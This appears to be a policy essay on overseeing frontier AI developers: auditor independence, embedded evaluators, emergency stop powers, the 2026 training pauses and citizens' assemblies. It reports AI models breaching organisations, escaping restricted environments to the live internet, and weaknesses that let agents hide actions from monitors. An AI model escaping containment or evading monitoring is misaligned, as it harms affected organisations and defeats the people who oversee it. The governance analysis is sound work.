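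According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed a draft of AB 1405 because there were no objective standards for judging an AI auditor's quality. Without them, a registry might give bad auditors a registration number they could advertise to look credible. The law partly addresses this concern by requiring auditors to disclose their methods and list anything they could not examine. But the report goes to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

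Illinois is the only state that will require large frontier developers to be audited. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026, and the annual audits begin in 2028. The act lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying.

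The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. The developer decides what to redact, on grounds such as trade secrets or national security. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. But the Act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently thought the state might obtain some.

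The audit is also limited, because it checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, and the developer writes its own framework. A company that sets undemanding thresholds could follow them and get an excellent report. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties apply only to large developers, those with revenues above $500 million, so a first penalty could never exceed 0.2% of a year's revenue, and bad publicity would probably worry these companies more.

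Virginia has ordered a study of government-licensed auditors, which Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill of June 2026 would have required, according to DLA Piper.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to accepting third-party evaluators who would work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Evaluators inside a company could examine models before anyone outside knew they existed, and could notice risky tests as they happened. An annual auditor in Illinois might not learn about an incident like the Hugging Face attack until months later.

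Both companies made the promise voluntarily, so the evaluators' independence will depend on their contracts. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for a law provides a useful standard. As quoted by the Assembly committee, it would require access to the developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report. The evaluator would publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the company's conclusions and whether the redactions were appropriate. It could generally publish anything else that wasn't confidential, including concerns about the company's behavior during the review. This is a much stronger right than Illinois gives its auditors, because the developer does the publishing there.

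Embedding evaluators in a company also makes them more likely to adopt its outlook. Government examiners have long worked in the offices of large American banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. He reported that they deferred too readily to the banks, and one person told him that capture had set in within three weeks. Rotating evaluators between companies every year or two would reduce this risk, though they would lose some of the knowledge that makes them useful.

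Sawaf argues that an overseer can be independent and still have deep access. He proposes a monitoring system that would run outside the developer's control but connect directly to the AI model, so that outside authorities could watch the model's behaviour in real time. This could reduce the social pressure on embedded staff. But the developer would still have to connect every copy of the model, and the authorities would need a way to find any it left out.

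The table compares who would control the evaluator under each arrangement.

| | Chooses | Pays | Grants access | May publish | May dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | Developer, from licensed bodies | Developer, as the customer | Developer, to keep its certificate | Private body publishes its standards | Developer can switch; commission can end the licence |
| SB 813 | Developer, from designated bodies | Developer | Developer, by agreement | Body reports its methods to the state | Developer; state can end the designation |
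| AB 1405 | Client, from registered auditors | Client | Client, with gaps recorded | Client receives the report | Client; state can remove the auditor from the registry |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Developer, as the law requires | Developer, after redacting | Developer can hire another next year |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer | By agreement | Developer | By agreement | Developer, unless its contract prevents it |

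In every row, the developer or client chooses the evaluator, as under the White House Accord. None of the arrangements uses Gujarat's random assignment or central pool.

### Competition and lenient verifiers

Supporters of private verifiers argue that these bodies would be faster and more skilled than a government agency. A private body could change its tests in a week, without formal rule-making, and pay salaries closer to those developers offer. Ball expects several bodies to try different methods, including AI systems that write tests or monitor compliance. Some might specialise in models that anyone can download, or in start-ups that build agents on other companies' models. Private verifiers could also work across state lines, so a developer would need to satisfy only one set of standards.

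Competition improves a service when customers want it to be good. A developer may want a careful verifier, because a serious fault could ruin the company, but it also wants a cheap certificate without delays. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett and colleagues examined millions of vehicle emissions tests in New York State and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of cars. A garage that failed a car was also less likely to see its owner again. A car's pollution mostly harms people other than its owner, just as many of the dangers from AI fall mostly on people other than the developer.

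Ball anticipates this by letting the commission revoke the licence of a private verifier it found negligent. Every developer the verifier had certified would then lose its legal protection at once. Suppose a lenient verifier would save a developer $20 million a year, and losing protection would cost it $500 million. The developer should avoid that verifier if it thinks the chance of revocation is above 4% a year. Developers that used the same verifier would also have reason to watch one another.

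The threat works only if developers believe it. After prosecutors charged the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 over its work for Enron, the firm collapsed, leaving four large auditors. In 2005, prosecutors agreed to defer charges against KPMG, one of the four, and many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of leaving only three. If one private body certified most of the frontier industry, a commission might be just as reluctant to close it. Smaller penalties, such as fines or a six-month ban on certifying new models, would help.

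Assigning auditors to developers would deal with the problem more directly. The commission could license several private bodies, decide which of them audits which developer, and pay them from a levy. This would keep the private sector's speed and skill but remove developers' power to reward lenient auditors. The commission could keep Ball's specialist bodies by assigning verifiers within each speciality. Verifiers would compete less on price, but that seems a small loss compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The system would probably have to be compulsory, because a developer that could leave would still have leverage over its auditor.

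The other main objection is to protecting developers from lawsuits. A developer usually knows more than its verifier about how people misuse its models, and the fear of paying damages gives it a reason to act on that knowledge. Ball replies that courts are a poor way to govern such a widely used technology. Nobody can sue the telephone company because a fraudster made a call. Juries without technical knowledge would write the first safety standards, and only about half of the money awarded in such cases reaches victims. He would also accept weaker protection, such as a version that doesn't cover incidents causing more than $500 million in damage.

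A telephone company adds very little to a fraudster's skill, so the comparison with telephones is less convincing for a model that can find unknown flaws in software. Ball's limit would still allow lawsuits over the worst disasters, but the largest could cost more than the developer is worth, and the developer would then never pay in full. Lawsuits may therefore have the most influence over moderate harms, but Ball would protect certified companies from lawsuits over those.

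An earlier draft of California's SB 813 might have given developers of certified models a legal presumption in their favour, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The final law is a compromise under which a court may consider that an audit took place, but the audit doesn't decide the case. Victims keep their right to sue, and a careful developer gets some credit for hiring an outside auditor. That credit may be too small to persuade a careless developer to do the same, which is a good reason to make audits compulsory, as Illinois has done.

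## Emergency decisions and the right to make them

When an AI model gets past its restrictions, someone may have to stop it within hours, and an annual audit like the one Illinois requires won't help with that. Dividing authority makes quick decisions harder, but a single official who could stop any model immediately might use that power against a company they disliked.

The time available for emergency decisions may be shrinking. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) cites METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI does more of the work. At that rate, a three-month review must cover as much progress as a six-month review did before. *AI Needs an Accountability Architecture* (Karoum, 2026) also describes AI as outpacing the institutions that should govern it, and offers a seven-step plan in response.

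### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI announced two broad pauses between July and September 2026, and Anthropic announced a narrower one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, gives the background to the first pause: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety. Anthropic described its pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a month after disclosing that its models had breached three organisations. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

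| | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, August | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the problem | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI traced it and assessed Astra | Anthropic disclosed the breaches | OpenAI |
| Who ordered the pause | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What it covered | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks; the largest planned run until 28 August | External cybersecurity evaluations; riskier training environments for several weeks | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models |
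| Outside body with a duty to verify it | None | None | None |
| Who decided to resume | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |

OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services, which let them escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that takes more skill.

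OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For 22 days, twice the length of the pause, a rival or government that relied on OpenAI's public statements had reason to think training was still paused. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

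Companies are well placed to stop their own work, because their staff can see a problem first and halt a run without asking anyone. They are much less suited to deciding when to restart, since every idle day costs them money and may help a rival. An outside authority would therefore be more useful in deciding when to resume than when to stop. It would also help when managers ignore a warning, as OpenAI's reportedly did before the Hugging Face attack.

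### Who else can order a stop

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls, under a law that Congress wrote for another purpose, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House reportedly also pressed OpenAI to limit a release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. It cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. The episode shows that a government can act quickly, but a company that negotiates in private to restore access to its models may feel obliged to the officials who agreed, and the public cannot tell whether the danger has passed.

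Several bills in Congress would create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*. At the end of that month, Dario Amodei proposed letting the government block models that fail independent safety tests. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could be used to help develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants governments to ensure that people can identify problems in AI systems and intervene. He hopes for an international agreement in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

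Aviation shows why it helps to have several authorities that can order a stop. After the second 737 MAX crash, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. None needed the others' permission, and the American regulator, which had relied heavily on Boeing, was among the last to act. It let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, while the European regulator carried out its own review and waited until January 2021.

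Each aviation authority, however, controls its own airspace, whereas several authorities might have power over the same AI training run, so they need to agree in advance on who does what. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) similarly argues that governments should not improvise crisis channels between the United States and China.

### An early-warning system from banking

Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators mostly checked whether each bank was sound and paid too little attention to risks that many banks shared, such as large holdings of similar mortgage investments. Macro-prudential regulation, which expanded after the crisis, deals with risks that build up across a whole industry. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a similar approach for the models that AI developers use internally, which are often more capable than the ones they sell. The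 system would have one layer for warnings and another for safeguards.

In the warning layer, company staff, outside evaluators and independent researchers would send reports in a standard format to a government coordinator. The reports would cover dangerous abilities, signs that a model was escaping control, security breaches and hidden flaws in a model's goals. The coordinator would rank the reports by severity and pass them to expert groups on cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. Each group would have agreed on its first steps beforehand, such as isolating a network or revoking access.

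The safeguards layer would use three indicators to decide how tightly a developer must control each model:

- **Effective compute-at-risk** multiplies the computing power used for training by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and the other for how many systems and people it can reach.
- **Cumulative red-team hours** adds up the time experts have spent attacking the model, giving more weight to independent experts with deep access.
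- **The alignment robustness score** measures, from 0 to 1, how consistently the model keeps to its safety rules under pressure.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^26 operations, and it scores 0.9 for autonomy and 0.5 for reach. Its compute-at-risk is 1.8 × 10^26. If the developer isolates the model and its reach falls to 0.01, its compute-at-risk drops to 3.6 × 10^24. For testing, Mehta suggests a provisional weight of 0.2 for ordinary access to a model and 1.0 for full access to its internals. A thousand hours of testing by fully independent experts would therefore count as 200 with ordinary access and 1,000 with full access. High risk, little testing or low robustness would lead to stricter controls, such as fewer tools for the model, slower deployment and more audits.

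A serious weakness of the reach score is that it would have been low for the agents that attacked Hugging Face just before the attack, because they were supposed to be isolated. Mehta sets a minimum score for the most capable models, but the right minimum depends on how likely isolation is to fail, which is what the regulator most needs to know.

Three things could tighten the controls. Controls could tighten at once if a model crossed a preset danger threshold. The coordinator would also look for the same problem at several companies, such as a trick that defeated two developers' safeguards within one reporting period. A Capability Surge Index would track how fast total compute-at-risk was growing among the most important developers, alongside test results. The coordinator would have to respond to the index publicly, with reasons, but could decide not to act. Controls could relax again when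 progress slowed.

The search for shared problems is the most valuable part. If Anthropic had noticed and reported its first breach in April, a coordinator could have warned OpenAI months before the attack on Hugging Face.

The index is less convincing. Mehta scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, so if every developer's models became more autonomous together, their scores would hardly change. The supplementary tests might detect this. Experience in banking also suggests officials may be slow to use discretion. In 2016 the Federal Reserve finalised its version of the buffer that rises in good times, but it kept the buffer at zero throughout the boom that ended in 2020.

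A coordinator with this much information could also abuse it, by spying on companies or punishing those out of favour. Mehta would limit by law what officials may do with the reports and keep model weights and user data out of them. An oversight board would include companies and civil society, courts could review major decisions, and the system would expire unless legislators renewed it. These safeguards matter because Mehta suggests that, in the United States, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau receive the reports, and that department used export controls against Anthropic in June.

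Mehta also acknowledges that the comparison with banks has limits, because a central bank can lend money in a panic but nobody has an equivalent remedy once a dangerous model has spread. Precise-looking scores might also create false confidence. The expert groups would refer the most severe cases to the National Security Council, which advises the president, so the proposal does not settle who should have the power to stop a model.

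### Seventy-two hours

Suppose an outside evaluator works at a developer's offices. At nine on Monday morning she finds that a model in training can get past its network restrictions and run programs on computers outside the company. She does not know whether it has already done so.

Under a single regulator, she calls the duty officer, who orders the developer to halt the run by one o'clock. The regulator's staff repeat the test on Tuesday, and by Thursday morning its director must decide whether training can resume. This is fast, and everyone knows who is responsible. But the regulator wrote the rules, ran the test and gave the order, and it will also investigate any mistakes it made. If the director misreads the evidence or yields to pressure from the president, nobody else can step in that week. He might also keep the stop in place for months because he fears being blamed for lifting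 it too soon.

When several bodies oversee the model without coordinating, the evaluator's contract requires her to inform the developer. Its engineers disagree about her result and refer it to a board committee that meets on Wednesday. A security agency wants the model kept running so the agency can study the behaviour, while a state official wants it shut down. If the finding counts as a reportable incident, New York's 72-hour reporting deadline falls on Thursday morning and California's falls 12 days later. Neither state's law gives an official the power to halt the run, and the model is still training on Thursday.

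Under a layered regime, the law names four bodies that can each order a stop of up to 72 hours: the evaluator's organisation, the developer's board committee, the national regulator and the cybersecurity agency. If the evaluator's organisation orders a stop at ten on Monday, the developer cuts the model's network access, saves its current state and preserves the logs. That afternoon a coordinator warns other developers and anyone whose computers the model may have reached. On Tuesday a different evaluator, which the developer did not choose, repeats the test. On Wednesday a panel of judges with technical advisers hears from both sides. By ten on Thursday the panel must extend the stop or let it end, and publish its reasons.

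| Function | Single regulator | Uncoordinated bodies | Layered regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | Regulator | Several bodies, with different rules | Legislature, before the emergency |
| Testing | Regulator | Developer repeats the test | Separate evaluator repeats the test |
| Permitting training to resume | Regulator | Developer | Panel |
| Enforcing | Regulator, within four hours | Nobody has clear authority | Any of four bodies, within an hour |
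| Reviewing decisions | Courts, probably weeks later | No agreed route | Panel within 72 hours, then courts |
| Investigating | Regulator | Several bodies want the same logs | Independent investigators |
| Main risk | One person's error or ambition | Nobody acts, or orders conflict | Needless stops, or a panel that approves everything |

The layered regime is much more likely to stop a dangerous run. If each of the four bodies had a 30% chance of failing to act, and they failed independently, all four would fail less than 1% of the time. In practice they might all rely on the same evaluator, which would make the real figure higher.

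Letting any one body order a stop would also produce more false alarms, but the 72-hour limit reduces the time lost to them. Suppose each body has a 3% chance of ordering a needless stop in a given month. At least one would do so in about 11% of months, and the developer would lose roughly four days a year. If the body that ordered the stop could keep it in place for a month, the loss would be about 41 days. A developer can usually resume training from a saved state, so most of the direct cost is idle chips. For 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a 72-hour stop would cost about $14 million. A pessimistic body could delay a sound project for three days but could not block it permanently.

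English law uses a similar arrangement for arrests. Police can usually hold a suspect without charge for 24 hours, and a senior officer can extend this to 36 hours for more serious offences. Only magistrates can authorise longer detention, up to 96 hours. The law lets police act quickly on little evidence but requires a different institution to approve a long detention.

Legislators would have to close two loopholes in the AI version. Four bodies could halt a run for 12 days without going to the panel by ordering stops one after another, so each finding should justify only one short stop. The panel might also fail to decide in time. Ending the stop automatically could then reward a developer for delaying the hearing, while continuing it indefinitely would let the panel block a model by doing nothing. A single automatic extension of another 72 hours would be a reasonable compromise.

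### When overseers can delegate to AI

Nobody could read everything that thousands of AI agents do in an hour, so overseers will need AI help. OpenAI has already used agents to find the flaws it had to fix before training resumed. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for suitable limits on such delegation in administrative law, which governs public agencies. Legislators delegate work to agencies that have more expertise than legislators do but may drift from their original purpose, and people who rely on an AI overseer would face much the same problem.

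Congress must give an agency a clear principle to follow, and must be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Caputo suggests that an AI system's task should be similarly narrow. For some matters, such as the thresholds for critical risks or the military use of autonomous AI, people might need to make the decision or closely direct the work. An AI could research and propose a threshold, which an accountable person would then accept or reject.

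Courts also require agencies to consider the evidence and give their real reasons, which lets judges check decisions they could not have made themselves. In 1983 the US Supreme Court overturned an agency's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. The judges could see that the agency had given no reason for abandoning airbags altogether, even without knowing how to design one. Agencies usually have to invite public comments on new rules too, and Caputo thinks AI systems that help make rules should have to take people's views into account.

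Requiring reasons may work less well for AI than for officials, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes researchers will eventually understand a model's reasoning better than anyone can understand an official's. That is possible, but it still seems some way off, given the British finding that most summaries of Astra's reasoning could be missing during long simulated attacks.

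In an emergency, it is safer to let AI find reasons to stop than reasons to continue. If an AI tester reports a way out of a restricted environment, an engineer can try it, but nobody can easily confirm a report that there is no way out, because the tester may have missed one or hidden one. An AI monitor could therefore suspend a single agent immediately and alert the people who can halt the whole run, but it should not be able to lift a stop. It also should not halt whole runs by itself. If it checked a million actions a day and raised a false alarm on one in every 100,000, it would order ten needless stops a day.

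Human approval does not always work as a safeguard. Tech Policy Press' *Where is accountability when governments deploy AI* says that a human reviewer preserved accountability when software only flagged risks or ranked options for officials, but it warns of an "oversight fallacy" now that AI systems make more of the judgements. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* adds that an agent can run several decisions together, so the chance to intervene may have passed before anyone sees the result. It proposes building in points where the agent must wait for a person. That person also needs enough time and information to refuse.

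### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

Before a panel of judges can decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable to the people who would bear it. Many of those people have little say in that decision. According to a commentary in IPS Journal, technology executives gave all but one of the outside briefings when the UN Security Council discussed AI in September 2026. Apart from the representatives of member states, no woman and nobody from civil society or the poorer countries of the Global South spoke. The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China has 15%, according to The Korea Times, so governments elsewhere have little control over the pace of development.

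In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a global citizens' assembly. It would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Landemore, Sorota and Tang had already argued for choosing citizens at random in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023).

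Landemore compares the AI race to a stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Each would prefer a share of the stag but will settle for a hare if he doubts the others. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 2, and waiting for a stag that escapes is worth nothing. A hunter should stay if there is more than a 50% chance that everyone else will. If there are four other hunters and each is 80% likely to stay, the chance that all four stay is 41%. If each is 90% likely to stay, it rises to 66%, so a small increase in trust can change the outcome.

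Landemore thinks developers and governments need verification and a witness whom all sides believe in order to create that trust. Evaluators hired by the companies cannot reassure a rival government, especially if they apply the companies' own thresholds. OpenAI's three-week silence about resuming its training illustrates the problem.

The comparison works only if everyone prefers a safe, shared slowdown to winning alone. A government that expects being first to bring lasting military superiority, and values that more than a shared slowdown, will race even if it trusts its rivals completely. According to Kornbluh, President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI. An assembly might still make it harder for leaders to take that position by showing what informed citizens want, but better assurance alone would not change the leaders' goals.

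The usual objection to such proposals is that ordinary citizens lack the necessary knowledge. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." The objection is strong if an assembly is asked to judge a security test, but weaker if it is asked what risks people should have to accept, since experts have no special authority on that question. Members can also learn. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes an American council of 100 randomly chosen citizens, who would be briefed for three months before choosing among written sets of values for AI models.

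The more serious objection is that an assembly can't make anyone act on its recommendations. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, parliament called a referendum, and in 2018 voters agreed. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them. A global assembly would have no parliament to act on its proposals. If organisers chose 1,000 members in proportion to population, about 40 would be American and 170 Chinese, so people from the two countries with most of the computing power would hold about a fifth of the seats. That is fair to the rest of the world, but it gives the American and Chinese governments an easy excuse to ignore the result. Frazier's council would have more leverage, because only developers that adopted one of its chosen sets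 of values could get certain federal contracts, though a company could still give up the contracts.

No citizens' assembly could deliberate and decide in 72 hours. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could instead set limits for officials before an emergency and judge afterwards whether they had acted legitimately. In the layered regime, citizens could help decide which findings justify a stop, how long it may last and who sits on the panel. National assemblies could start this work without waiting for a global one, provided legislators had to respond to their recommendations by a fixed date.
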